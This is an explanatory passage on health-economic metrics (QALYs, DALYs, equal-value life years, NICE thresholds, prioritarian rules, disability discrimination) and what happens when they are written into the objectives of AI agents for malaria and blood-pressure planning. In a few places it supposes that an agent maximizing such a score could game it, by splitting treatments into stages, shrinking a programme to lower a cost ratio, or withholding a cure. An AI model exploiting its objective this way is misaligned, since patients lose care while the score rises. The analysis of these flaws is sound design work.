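Hᵢ is the number of QALYs person i has over their lifetime, and the weight v falls as H rises. Suppose QALYs count fully until someone's lifetime total reaches 70, and count half after that. Ann has already had 70, so her 5 QALYs count as 2.5. Ben's count as 5, so the agent treats him.

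The argument is more persuasive for extending life than for relieving pain. Many people would give a 30-year-old priority over an 85-year-old for a treatment that adds years of life. Far fewer would say that the 85-year-old's pain matters half as much, but an age weight on all QALYs implies that it does.

A social welfare function is a more general tool. It is a rule for ranking distributions of well-being across a population, and the legal scholar Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, compares the main kinds. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, w. A prioritarian rule first puts each person's well-being through a function g that rises more and more slowly, so that a gain to someone badly off raises the total more:

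utilitarian: W = Σ wᵢ

prioritarian: W = Σ g(wᵢ)

In one of Adler's examples, g is the square root. One outcome leaves two people at 25 and 81, and another leaves both at 50. The utilitarian rule ranks the unequal outcome higher, by 106 to 100, but the square-root rule ranks the equal one higher, by 14.14 (7.07 + 7.07) to 14 (5 + 9).

If lifetime QALYs stand in for well-being, treating Ann raises the sum of the square roots by √75 − √70 ≈ 0.29, and treating Ben raises it by √32 − √27 ≈ 0.46.

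| Rule | Benefit of treating Ann | Benefit of treating Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 5 | 5 |
| NICE's severity weights | 8.5 | 6 |
| Fair innings of 70 QALYs | 2.5 | 5 |
| Square root of lifetime QALYs | 0.29 | 0.46 |

"Priority to the worse off" is therefore too vague an instruction for an agent. Ann is worse off than Ben if only the future counts, but better off if the past counts too. Adler's own measure of well-being also includes income, so Ann might get priority again if she had been poor all her life and Ben were rich.

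The designer must also choose how sharply g bends. A nearly straight g makes the rule behave like the simple sum, while a very sharp bend brings it close to leximin, which compares the worst-off people first. Leximin would take any amount from a better-off person to help a worse-off one slightly, as long as the better-off person stayed above the level where the worse-off one started. Adler rejects leximin as absolutist.

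A formal argument for the simple sum comes from choices under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people ends up at 81 and which at 25, and the alternative is 50 for each. Each person's expected result from the toss is 53, so both have reason to prefer it. But however the coin lands, the square-root rule ranks the result below 50 each. A planner who follows that rule must either reject the toss, which improves both people's prospects, or accept it knowing that the result will be worse by the planner's own standard. Adler shows that this conflict arises for every rule that counts narrowing a gap between two people as an improvement when the total stays the same. This is one of several impossibility results in social choice theory. The simple sum avoids the conflict because the toss always gives a total of 106, compared with 100 for the alternative.

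Adler still favours the prioritarian rule and would turn down the coin toss. The planner can be sure that one of the two people would want the 50 if they knew how the coin would land. An agent that maximized the expected value of a square-root reward would make the same choice, because it would apply the square root to each outcome before averaging. A designer who cares more about people's prospects would have to average first, which the standard formula for expected reward doesn't do.

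### The three programmes with weights

Each child in programme A would lose about 26.5 discounted QALYs by dying, and each 60-year-old in B about 14.4. On absolute shortfall alone, A gets a weight of 1.7 and B gets 1.2. But B's patients would lose all their remaining QALYs, so their proportional shortfall is 1 and NICE's full rule gives them 1.7 as well. The table assumes that C's participants fall below both cut-offs, stay below 70 lifetime QALYs, and would have 60 without the programme.

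| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 750 | 480 | 800 |
| Severity, absolute shortfall only | 1,275 | 576 | 800 |
| Severity, NICE's full rule | 1,275 | 816 | 800 |
| Fair innings of 70 QALYs | 700 | 360 | 800 |
| Square root of lifetime QALYs | 67 | 29 | 51 |

Severity weights put A first, and whether B or C comes second depends on whether the weights use one measure of shortfall or two. These scores don't discount the programmes' own benefits. NICE would discount those at 3.5% too, which gives scores of 734 for C, 587 for B and 451 for A. A would therefore come last under NICE's full method, despite its weight of 1.7.

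The square-root rule favours A because a child who dies at 5 has had so little life. If C's participants were so ill that they could expect fewer than about 35 QALYs in their whole lives, the rule would rank C above A.

A's weight also depends on how the agent describes its patients. If A treats ten children who are about to die, their proportional shortfall is 100% and the weight is 1.7. If A vaccinates 1,000 children, of whom ten would otherwise have died, the average shortfall is 1% and the weight is 1. The same ten children survive, but A's score falls from 1,275 to 750, and A drops from first place to last under NICE's full rule. Severity weights favour rescue over prevention, and anyone checking the agent's work would need to see how it grouped the patients.

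Small gains still add up under all of these weights. C needs 938 participants to beat A under the simple sum, 1,594 with a weight of 1.7 on A, and 1,304 under the square-root rule. A designer who thinks that no number of small improvements should outweigh a child's life needs a separate constraint.

### What a QALY should cost

The agent in the running example has money for exactly one programme. But a health service usually considers one treatment at a time, so it needs a maximum price per QALY, called a threshold. If each programme cost £24 million, C would cost £30,000 per QALY, A £32,000 and B £50,000. The service would approve only C at a threshold of £30,000, and both C and A at £35,000.

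One way to set the threshold is by what the health service gives up elsewhere. Money spent on a new medicine can't pay for nurses or hip operations, so a medicine improves the population's health only if it gains more QALYs than the care it displaces. With k as the cost of gaining a QALY through existing care:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − extra cost / k

Economists at the University of York estimate k at £5,000 to £15,000, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*. Even at £15,000, programme C's £24 million would gain 1,600 QALYs elsewhere, so funding C would lose 800 QALYs overall. An agent that could also spend its money on ordinary care would choose none of the three programmes.

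The other way is to ask what society would pay for a QALY, given everything else it could buy. That figure helps a government decide how large the health budget should be, but it is a poor guide to spending a fixed budget. If people would pay £35,000 for a QALY and ordinary care can still supply one for £15,000, the budget is too small, and any extra money should go to ordinary care first.

The manual endorses the first approach. It says the right maximum is the opportunity cost of the programmes that new technologies displace, but that NICE lacks the information to calculate this precisely and so uses a range. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for more than twenty years and has been £25,000 to £35,000 since 24 March 2026.

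The government announced the rise on 1 December 2025 along with a trade agreement that freed British medicine exports to the United States from tariffs. No new estimate of displaced care prompted it. NICE (2025) described the purpose as supporting the pharmaceutical sector "while preserving patient access". The ABPI had wanted the threshold doubled, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. Protecting exports may be a good reason to pay more for medicines, but it is a trade policy reason, so an agent that took £35,000 as a measure of what health is worth would be misreading the figure.

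The severity weights also multiply the threshold. According to *NICE's new methods*, they effectively raised the old upper limit to £36,000 per QALY for moderately severe diseases and £51,000 for very severe ones. The new limit raises those figures to £42,000 and £59,500.

NICE already approved 91% of the roughly 70 medicines it evaluated each year, and it expected the higher range to add three to five approvals. Early results look better than that, but they come from industry. The ABPI counts nine extra treatments in the first three months. On 19 November 2026 it estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, 2026). In a consultancy's conference abstract, *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?*, Andrews and Macaulay found that 42.3%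 of appraisals ended in a recommendation between March and June 2026, compared with 33.0% in 2025. Their rates are well below 91% partly because they include appraisals that ended when a company submitted no evidence, and the share of those fell from 24.2% to 19.2%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the change. Between the announcement and March, NICE held back decisions on medicines that failed under the old range but might pass under the new one. Releasing them together would have raised approvals in the first months, so nine in three months does not imply 36 a year. The samples are also small (54 appraisals after the change and 76 in the year before the announcement), so a gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance.

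None of these counts includes the patients who lose. Karl Claxton, a health economist at York, puts the eventual cost of the higher threshold at around £5 billion. Wes Streeting, the health secretary at the time, suggested about £1 billion for the wider deal and promised not to cut services to pay for it. Ed Wilson, a health economist at Exeter, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that patients could still lose out under that promise, because the new money could have gone to shorter waiting lists or medication reviews, which probably gain more health per pound. In his view, the losers will be "every other NHS patient". Other economists think it is too early to tell, and the size of the loss depends on what a QALY costs in existing care, for which York's range is disputed. But at any figure in that range, when the NHS buys a medicine at £35,000 per QALY, other patients lose more than twice as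 much health as the medicine provides.

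## Checking a metric for unfairness to disabled people

So far, Programme A's scores have been calculated for ten children who live in full health after being saved. If they instead have a lasting disability with a quality weight of 0.6, the programme still prevents ten deaths and adds 75 years to each life, but each child gains 75 × 0.6 = 45 QALYs, so A scores 450 instead of 750. Under England's new weights, C scores about 500 and B scores 480, so A drops from first to last. An agent maximizing QALYs would have saved these children if they had not been disabled.

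The objection applies to any metric that multiplies added years by a quality weight. If a disability lowers the weight below 1, extending a disabled person's life scores less than extending the life of someone in full health by the same number of years. *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016) gives the example of two patients who need a liver transplant and would each live 20 years with one. The transplant gains 20 QALYs for the patient who is otherwise healthy, but only 11 for the patient with paraplegia, which is given a weight of 0.55.

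The weights can be much lower than that. *Is the QALY Fit for Purpose?* (Browne, Cryer and Stevens, 2021) cites an economic model that gave one stage of Duchenne muscular dystrophy a weight of 0.21, so ten more years at that stage would count as 2.1 QALYs. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, which publishes criticism of QALYs, paid for the paper. The paper describes the partnership as a coalition of patients, disabled people and others involved in health care, but does not name the partnership's funders. Drug companies stand to gain from any measure that credits their medicines with more health.

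DALYs have the same problem if the analyst counts the survivors' disability. Saving a child prevents 75 years of lost life, but the child then lives those years with a disability weighted 0.4. This adds back 30 DALYs and leaves 45 averted.

Low weights can also help disabled people, because they leave more to gain from treatments that improve health. *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026), from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, announces a study that found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. Whatever the average effect, each year of life gained from a life-saving treatment counts for less when the patient's weight is below 1 than when it is 1.

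### Double jeopardy

In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris argued that QALYs put people in "double jeopardy". Misfortune first leaves someone with a poor quality of life, and QALYs then count that against them when they need treatment to survive.

Harris accepts QALYs for choosing between two treatments for the same patient. That patient might well prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort. But that does not mean a person facing three uncomfortable years must agree to die so that somebody else can have one healthy year. Harris argues that a life is valuable mainly to the person living it, so each life should count for one. A health service should save as many lives as it can before it spends money on improving them, with rare exceptions for terrible pain.

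That rule would fund B, which prevents the most deaths, whether or not A's children were disabled. It would also give no weight to the 75 years that each child stands to gain, and C's participants would have to wait until nobody was left to save. John and colleagues object that most people would rather cure many patients of lifelong pain than keep one person alive for a few more days. They add that it is unclear what counts as saving a life once. A patient in intensive care may need a ventilator, a feeding tube and several drugs to survive, which could count as one rescue or many.

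*Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, by Singer, McKie and colleagues, defended QALYs against Harris. According to John and colleagues, it argued that people should choose a rule without knowing who they will turn out to be. Suppose two 40-year-olds will die unless treated, either could live to 80 with treatment, and only one can be treated. One has had a quality-of-life weight of 1 all their life, and the other has had a weight of 0.55.

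| Rule | If they turn out to be the healthy person | If they turn out to be the disabled person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the healthy person | 80 QALYs | 22 QALYs | 51 |
| Save the disabled person | 40 QALYs | 44 QALYs | 42 |

Someone who wants the highest average would choose to save the healthy person. But the worst result under that rule is 22 QALYs, compared with 40 under the other rule, and a cautious person could reasonably refuse the risk. John and colleagues therefore conclude that the argument persuades only people who already accept that we should maximize the expected total. Harris was not persuaded, and maintained in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995) that QALYs remain open to the charge.

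### Why a designer cannot just ignore disability

One remedy is to give every year of life a weight of 1, so that saving a disabled child would score 75, the same as saving any other child. But a cure would then gain 1 − 1 = 0, which is why the Dutch team defended disability weights against Arnesen and Nord.

John and colleagues call this the "QALY trap" and show that it doesn't depend on QALYs. Many people hold three beliefs:

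- Saving a disabled person who stays disabled is as good as saving a healthy person.
- Saving a disabled person and curing the disability is better than saving them without a cure.
- Saving a disabled person and curing them is as good as saving a healthy person, because both end up in full health.

These beliefs conflict. If saving and curing a disabled person is better than saving them without a cure, and saving them without a cure is as good as saving a healthy person, then saving and curing them must be better than saving a healthy person. The philosopher Frances Kamm keeps all three beliefs by denying that "better than" has to work this way. John and colleagues reply that her approach lets the arrival of a third patient change which of the first two a doctor should treat. An agent that maximizes a single score could not follow Kamm anyway, because numerical scores always obey the rule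 she denies.

Another response is to deny that disability makes life worse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is a difference, like sex or race, that need not make life worse overall. John and colleagues find this much more plausible for deafness than for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys the ability to move and shortens life. Barnes also accepts that becoming disabled can be a serious loss, so a metric would still have to weigh preventing that loss against saving lives.

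Beckstead and Ord's *Bubbles under the wallpaper* argues that every way of ranking treatments has some unwelcome result. In its example, Alice and Beth, both 20, will die unless treated, and only one can be treated. Treatment would give Alice 45 years of life without sight. It would give Beth either 60 years without sight or 35 with it, and after careful thought she strongly prefers the 35. Choosing Alice's 45 years over Beth's 60 favours the smaller benefit. Choosing Beth's 60 over her 35 overrides her wishes and helps nobody. Choosing Beth's 35 over Alice's 45 counts blindness against Alice. Anyone who avoids all three results ends up ranking the options in a circle.

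Blindness lowers the QALY score of Alice's option. With blindness weighted at 0.5, her option scores 22.5, while Beth's options score 30 and 35. Beckstead and Ord think it is far from clear that health services should abandon QALYs for this reason, given the alternatives. John and colleagues reply that a smaller benefit can deserve priority if it goes to someone worse off, and they favour a moderate prioritarian rule.

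The square root of lifetime QALYs is one such rule, and it reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. If A's children have been disabled from birth, A's score falls from 67 to 52, a drop of 23%, compared with 40% under the simple sum. A still ranks first, because C scores 32 with its smaller gain and B scores 29.

### When survival counts as a loss

A weight below zero has a worse effect. If the health of A's children were weighted at −0.1, saving them would score −75, so an agent maximizing QALYs would choose not to save them, even if saving them were free.

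*The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) shows how one such weight can affect other patients too. Suppose a treatment costs £38,000 per patient and adds ten years of life. For two patients with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, it costs about £12,700 per QALY. Adding a third patient at −0.1 lowers the average weight and raises the cost to about £22,800 per QALY, above a limit of £20,000. If the third patient's weight were 0, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY and all three could have the treatment. The first two patients lose the treatment because the metric counts the third patient's survival as harm.

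Weights below zero, which Britain's old value set gave to over a third of health states, reflect the public's view. When about 45,000 people in a Swedish study valued their own current health, even the worst state in the resulting value set had a weight of 0.34. Schneider argues that the public's view should not matter here anyway. People who would rather die than be confined to bed are judging their own lives, not suggesting that others in bed should go untreated. Patients who agree with them can refuse treatment. Young children like A's cannot make that choice, but Schneider doubts that the public's average preferences help much in deciding for them.

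The smallest fix is to count added years as worth at least zero. Schneider points out in a 2020 draft of the same paper that one extra year in a state below zero would then count the same as ten extra years or immediate death. An agent would no longer try to avoid saving the children, but it would have no reason to save them. Schneider would keep negative weights for treatments that improve health without changing how long people live. Moving someone from −0.1 to 0.2 would still correctly count as a gain of 0.3 QALYs a year.

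### What American law allows

The objection became prominent in the United States because of Oregon's plan to rank treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and pay only for those ranked high enough. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992. Beckstead and Ord describe the episode as an attempt to use QALYs that was defeated on anti-discrimination grounds.

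In 2010 Congress barred Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65, from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives. The law, quoted in a letter to the government from the asthma and allergy charity AAFA (2023), applies the same ban to similar measures that discount a life because of disability. Researchers may still calculate QALYs. The Inflation Reduction Act later gave Medicare the power to negotiate some drug prices. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, explain that Medicare may not use evidence in those negotiations in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.

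Between those two laws, the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, published a critical report, *Quality-Adjusted Life Years* (2019). It covers flaws in the questionnaires as well as the ethical objection.

In May 2024, the federal health department (HHS) issued the broadest rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*. It implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Its clause on value assessment, codified as *Value assessment methods* (2024), bars these organisations from using "any measure, assessment, or tool" that discounts life extension on the basis of disability to deny people equal access to care. Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act* notes that the rule is broader than the 2010 limit but still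 permits non-discriminatory uses. A hospital could apparently use QALYs to compare two migraine drugs, but it could not refuse a transplant because the patient's extra years would be weighted at 0.55. The wording also seems broad enough to cover the objective of an AI agent that allocates care.

The government's recent changes to the Section 504 rules concern other matters. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) delays deadlines for making websites and apps accessible, and a separate proposal concerns gender identity.

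A lawsuit is a greater threat. Seventeen states sued in 2024, and nine of them filed a new complaint in January 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Texas v. Becerra*, the complaint is entirely about the requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting, usually the community instead of an institution. But the disability rights group DREDF warned in its *Texas v. Kennedy Joint Statement* (2026) that the states had asked the court to declare the entire rule unlawful. *Texas v. Kennedy (formerly Texas v. Becerra)*, from the disability organisation The Arc, lists a final judgment among the case documents. A ruling against the whole rule would also remove the value assessment clause, so anyone relying on that clause should check the judgment's terms.

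### Equal-value life years and other repairs

In 1999 Erik Nord and colleagues proposed counting every added year of life as 1, whatever the patient's health, while still using quality weights for improvements in the years the patient would have lived anyway. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, uses a version called the equal-value life year. It gives every added year the average weight of American adults, 0.851:

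gain = (years the patient would have had anyway × rise in weight) + (added years × 0.851)

Suppose a patient has ten years left at a quality-of-life weight of 0.5, and a drug raises the weight to 0.6 and adds five years. The QALY gain is 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0. The gain in equal-value life years is 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.851 = 5.3, because this measure weights the added years at 0.851 instead of 0.6. Programme A scores 638 equal-value life years whether or not the children are disabled.

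*Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)*, from the Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), points out that this repair leaves improvements in health during the added years out of the score. If doctors could save A's children and also cure their disability, the score would still be 638. An agent maximizing the score would have no reason to provide the cure, and would have a reason to withhold it if it cost anything.

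In *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY*, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review says that it reports both the QALY and the evLY, and tells policymakers that this information "poses no risk of discrimination against any patient group". A committee can discuss why the two figures differ, but an agent needs a rule for combining them, and that rule would be another value judgment.

Equal-value life years can also give the same health gain different scores, depending on whether it comes from one treatment or several. Suppose a patient has ten years left at a weight of 0.5, and one treatment would give them 20 years in full health. Its score is 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.851 = 13.5. Now suppose one drug extends the patient's life to 20 years at 0.5, and a second then raises the weight to 1. The first drug scores 8.5 and the second scores 10, for a total of 18.5. In QALYs the total is 15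 either way. Lakdawalla and Doctor show that this inconsistency can arise whenever the standard treatment changes. An agent could exploit it by splitting treatments into stages, which would raise its score without any extra benefit to patients.

The measure can make an agent switch back and forth between two treatments. Suppose treatment P gives 10 years of life at a quality weight of 0.9, and treatment Q gives 12 years at 0.74. If P is the current treatment, the measure counts Q's two extra years at 0.851, so Q scores 9.1 (10 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.851) and P scores 9.0. If Q is the current treatment, P adds no years of life, so the measure reverts to QALYs, and P scores 9.0 to Q's 8.9.

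Another proposal, health years in total, counts each added year as 1 and adds credit for improvements in health during those years. Saving a disabled child without curing the disability scores 75, the same as saving a healthy child. Saving a disabled child and curing the disability scores 75 + 75 × 0.4 = 105, even though the cured child ends up no healthier than the healthy child, whose rescue scores 75. John and colleagues know of no philosopher who defends giving different values to identical outcomes like these.

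Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), which compares a patient's health after treatment with their usual health before the illness. A child who has always lived at a health weight of 0.6 and survives at 0.6 has returned to their usual health, so each added year counts as 1. The method avoids the inconsistencies of the other two, but Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge that it prevents discrimination only under certain assumptions about how people value health. It also gives a higher score to saving and curing a disabled child than to saving a healthy one. If the value of health rises with the square root of the weight, the scores are about 97 for the disabled child and 75 for the healthy one.

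### A check anyone can run

One test takes a programme that saves lives and changes only the disability status of the people it saves. Their number, their ages, the years they gain and the cost stay the same, so the programme's ranking should too. A second test supposes that the programme also cures the disability, in which case its score should rise. A metric that ignores disability altogether would pass the first test but fail the second.

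The table does this for programme A, with C's gain set at 0.10 and the children disabled from birth.

| Rule | A, healthy children | A, disabled children | A, disabled children also cured | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 750 | 450 | 750 | 480 | 500 |
| Equal-value life years | 638 | 638 | 638 | 408 | 500 |
| Health years in total | 750 | 750 | 1,050 | 480 | 500 |
| Square root of lifetime QALYs | 67 | 52 | 71 | 29 | 32 |

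Only QALYs change the ranking. With QALYs, A loses first place when the children's weight falls below about 0.67, and comes last below 0.64. Patients sometimes give their own condition a higher weight than the public does. If people with this disability gave it a weight of 0.8, A would score 600 and stay first. A tester should therefore try several weights. The tester should also record the scores as well as the order, because the square-root rule leaves A in first place here but gives disabled children a lower score, and they could lose their treatment if the agent had a stronger alternative.

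If the ranking changes, the designer has to decide whether to defend the result, as Beckstead and Ord might, or change the metric. Even if the ranking stays the same, the metric may still discriminate indirectly, as NICE conceded its new weights might. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines such discrimination by whether the burden on one group is disproportionate to the benefits for others. For example, equal-value life years and health years in total both rank A first whether or not the children are disabled, so C gets nothing. If C's 1,000 participants are disabled, these metrics may take money away from disabled people even though they pass the check.

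## Writing a health metric into an AI system's objective

In 2017, researchers at IBM and the University of Oxford set three AI agents to search for the best malaria policy for Rachuonyo South, a district in the highlands of western Kenya. Bent, Remy and colleagues (2017), in *Novel Exploration Techniques (NETs) for Malaria Policy Interventions*, describe how it worked. An agent chose two numbers: the share of people to cover with insecticide-treated bed nets and the share to cover by spraying homes with insecticide. OpenMalaria, a computer simulation of how the disease spreads, then played out five years of that policy. The agent's reward depended on this figure, the lower the better:

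cost per DALY averted = (cost of nets and spraying − savings on treatment) / DALYs averted

One simulation of 100,000 people took days, so the agents could not try every policy. Each agent ran 512 simulations in eight batches, using earlier results to choose the next batch. One fitted a smooth surface to the results and explored its highest and lowest points, another bred new policies from the best earlier ones, and the third trained a neural network.

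### How the malaria agents counted a death

To score a death, the paper takes L, the number of years between the person's age and 46.6, and calculates

years of life lost = L × 0.97^L

For anyone who dies after 46.6, L is 0.

The figure of 46.6 years is the life expectancy at birth in a life table for Butajira, Ethiopia. *Modeling the Cost Effectiveness of Malaria Control Interventions in the Highlands* (Stuckey, Stevenson and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of the Kenyan district, used the same table. It used the remaining life expectancy at each age, so the death of a 50-year-old counted as a loss. Bent and colleagues kept only the figure for newborns, so in their formula a death at 47 or later counts as no loss. An undated poster, Bent and Roberts's *Deploying Novel Exploration Techniques (NETs) for Malaria Policy Interventions*, gives 46.6 years as the life expectancy for Rachuonyo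 South, with no mention of Ethiopia.

The 0.97 is meant to discount future years by 3% a year, but the printed formula applies the last lost year's discount to every lost year. A newborn loses 46.6 years, and 0.97^46.6 is about 0.24, so each of those years, including the first, counts as 0.24 of a year.

| Age at death | Years before 46.6 | Printed formula | Standard discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
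| Newborn | 46.6 | 11.3 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 11.7 | 23.6 |
| 14 | 32.6 | 12.1 | 20.7 |
| 30 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 40 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 47 or over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the printed formula, the death of a 14-year-old is the greatest loss, and a newborn's death counts for about as much as a 24-year-old's. Even more strangely, if life expectancy rose to 80, a newborn's death would count for 7.0 years instead of 11.3, because the heavier discount would more than cancel the extra years.

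In the running example, this formula would give programme A a score of 117 years for saving ten children and programme B a score of zero for saving 24 people aged 60. If a designer noticed that 46.6 was too low and changed it to 80, A's score would fall to 76 and B's would rise to 261. C would score 800 either way, because the paper doesn't discount years lived with disability.

The formula probably distorted the 2017 results only slightly, because the agents could only decide how much of the whole population to cover. They could not send nets to particular households, such as those with young children. An agent with that option would have had a reason to protect teenagers before babies.

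Even without it, the formula makes deaths count for less in comparison with illness. For details of its DALY calculation, the paper refers readers to a 2013 study of bed nets by Briët and colleagues. The method in *Additional file 3 Health economics* puts an untreated, uncomplicated bout of malaria in a child under five at about five days with a disability weight of 0.211, or 0.003 DALYs. About 3,900 such bouts equal one newborn's death under the printed formula, compared with about 8,600 under standard discounting. (The same file gives severe malaria a weight of 0.6, without explaining the choice.)

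All of this assumes that the agents' program used the formula as printed, and the results suggest that it did. Stuckey and colleagues found that nets for 56% of people would avert about 1,410 deaths and 70,860 undiscounted DALYs, or about 50 DALYs per death. The agents' policies with similar net coverage mostly averted around 11,000 to 12,000 DALYs, or about 8 per death if they prevented as many deaths. Standard discounting would give more than 20 for each child, while the printed formula never gives more than 12.1. This evidence is indirect, since the two sets of simulations may have differed in other ways.

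The conference version of the paper, which has the same title, gives the same formula and constants (Bent, Remy and colleagues, 2018). IBM researchers then built an environment where others could test their own agents on malaria policy. Three competitions used it in 2019, according to *A Global Health Gym Environment for RL Applications* (Remy and Bent, 2020). That year's KDD Cup, a data science contest, included a malaria task of this kind.

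It is unclear whether the later environment kept the formula. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control* (Makondo, Folarin and colleagues, 2021) tests algorithms on that environment and refers readers to the 2018 paper for the DALY calculation. Starter code on Zindi, a site that hosts data science competitions, connects a competitor's agent to a remote server, so a competitor could enter without seeing how the reward counted a death.

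### Cost per DALY or total health

Correcting the formula would leave another problem, because the agents were minimizing a ratio. These are some of the best policies that two of them found:

| Agent | Nets | Spraying | Cost per DALY averted | DALYs averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-fitting | 60% | 4% | $28.90 | 11,800 |
| Surface-fitting | 69% | 0% | $30.90 | 13,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 55% | 0% | $25.50 | 8,690 |
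| Genetic algorithm | 55% | 21% | $26.80 | 11,600 |

The surface-fitting agent ranked the first policy above the second, although the second averts 1,200 more DALYs. Multiplying cost per DALY by DALYs averted gives net costs of about $341,000 and $402,000, so each additional DALY averted costs about $51. The genetic algorithm's top-ranked policy averts a quarter fewer DALYs than the policy ranked below it, but costs $1.30 less per DALY averted. Part of that gap in DALYs averted is probably random variation between simulation runs. In the earlier study, adding spraying for 70% of homes to nets for 56% of people averted only 620 more DALYs.

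Stuckey and colleagues reported the most cost-effective policy and the most beneficial one separately. The district's existing plan, with 56% using nets and 70% of homes sprayed, cost $4.29 per DALY averted. Raising net use to 80% and spraying to 90% cost $7.39 per DALY averted but averted 4,790 more DALYs, at about $54 for each extra one. Also screening and treating schoolchildren averted the most DALYs. Stuckey and colleagues considered all these options affordable for Kenya. They also listed factors outside the calculation, including whether households would accept spraying and whether mosquitoes would become resistant to the insecticide.

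The agents advised keeping or raising net coverage and sharply cutting or stopping spraying. That may have been sound, given how little spraying added in the earlier study. If anything, the agents' figures understated the cost of spraying. They match the cost of a single round at 73 cents per person covered, although the district sprays every year and the simulation covers five years. Bent and colleagues also recognized the limits of the ratio and advised spending any additional money on wider net coverage to improve health further. But that advice came from the researchers, and nothing in the reward would have led an agent to it.

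Minimizing cost per QALY is a poor objective for an agent that chooses one policy and stops, though a low ratio is a sensible guide for someone who keeps buying the cheapest health available until the budget runs out. Suppose programme C costs £30,000 per QALY for its 1,000 participants, but an agent could instead run it for only the ten easiest to reach, at £25,000 per QALY. An agent minimizing the ratio would choose the smaller version, gaining 8 QALYs instead of 800 and leaving almost all the money unspent.

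An agent that maximized total DALYs averted with no limit on spending would have the opposite fault, because it would pay any price to avert one more. The designer can fix a budget, or set a price for a DALY and maximize net health benefit, defined here as DALYs averted − (net cost ÷ price per DALY). *Additional file 3 Health economics* does this with a price of about $235, which is a 1993 World Bank ceiling of $150 adjusted for inflation. At that price, the surface-fitting agent's policy with more nets scores about 11,290 and its other policy about 10,350. The policy with more nets scores higher at any price above about $51. Using a ratio lets a designer avoid naming a price, but an agent that chooses the cheaper policy implicitly values a DALY at less than about $51.

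Ratios can also rank policies wrongly when they are negative. The poster by Bent and Roberts reports a different set of results, in which some policies cost about −$10 per DALY averted because they saved more on treatment than they cost. Suppose two policies each save $10,000, and one averts 1,000 DALYs while the other averts 2,000. Their ratios are −$10 and −$5, so an agent seeking the lowest ratio would choose the policy that averts half as many DALYs. It would prefer to both a policy that cost $10,000 and caused 100 extra DALYs, because that policy's ratio would be −$100.

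That last case could arise by chance. Stuckey and colleagues simulated a small screening programme in schools, and the middle half of the results ranged from 2,120 DALYs added to 12,750 averted. A policy that gave hardly anyone nets or spraying would also avert very few DALYs, so random variation could push its result below zero.

### The blood pressure planner

Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, apply a QALY objective to individual treatment. Their planner chooses each year between 21 combinations of up to five blood pressure drugs, at half or standard dose. They tested it on simulated patients based on American survey data, representing 16.72 million Black and White adults aged 50 to 54 who had never had a heart attack or stroke. The yearly reward is

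reward = quality weight of the patient's condition − penalty for taking medication

and each later year counts for 0.97 times as much as the year before.

The quality weights come from Kohli-Lynch and colleagues' 2019 study of the cost-effectiveness of statins, the medication penalties from earlier research on blood pressure treatment, and the 0.97 from a handbook on cost-effectiveness analysis. Reusing published figures makes studies easier to compare, but it means nobody chose these values for this planner. The paper's table of parameters includes the penalties but not the quality weights, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out how much less weight the planner gives to life after a stroke.

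The penalty is 0.002 for a full dose and 0.001 for a half dose. Taking a full dose every day for a year therefore counts as a loss of about 18 hours of healthy life. That may be right for someone who hardly notices the pill, but a patient whose drug makes them dizzy might put the loss at ten or twenty times as much, and the planner would then treat them too aggressively.

The penalty also depends on the dose, not the number of pills, so two drugs at half dose carry the same penalty as one at full dose. According to the paper's figures, a half dose lowers systolic pressure by 3.7 points and a full dose by 5.5, so two half doses would lower it by 7.4 if their effects add up. The planner's objective therefore favors two drugs, even for a patient who dislikes taking pills and might prefer one.

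Chen and Marrero's main innovation is to even out results among similar patients. They first let the planner learn without this adjustment and find the patient in each group with the highest expected QALYs. During further training, they penalize large differences within the group and pull the others' predicted outcomes towards the best patient's. The results for the high-risk group show the effect:

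| High-risk patients | Best-off | Median | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without evening out | 19.78 | 18.64 | 17.06 |
| With evening out | 19.78 | 19.63 | 19.37 |

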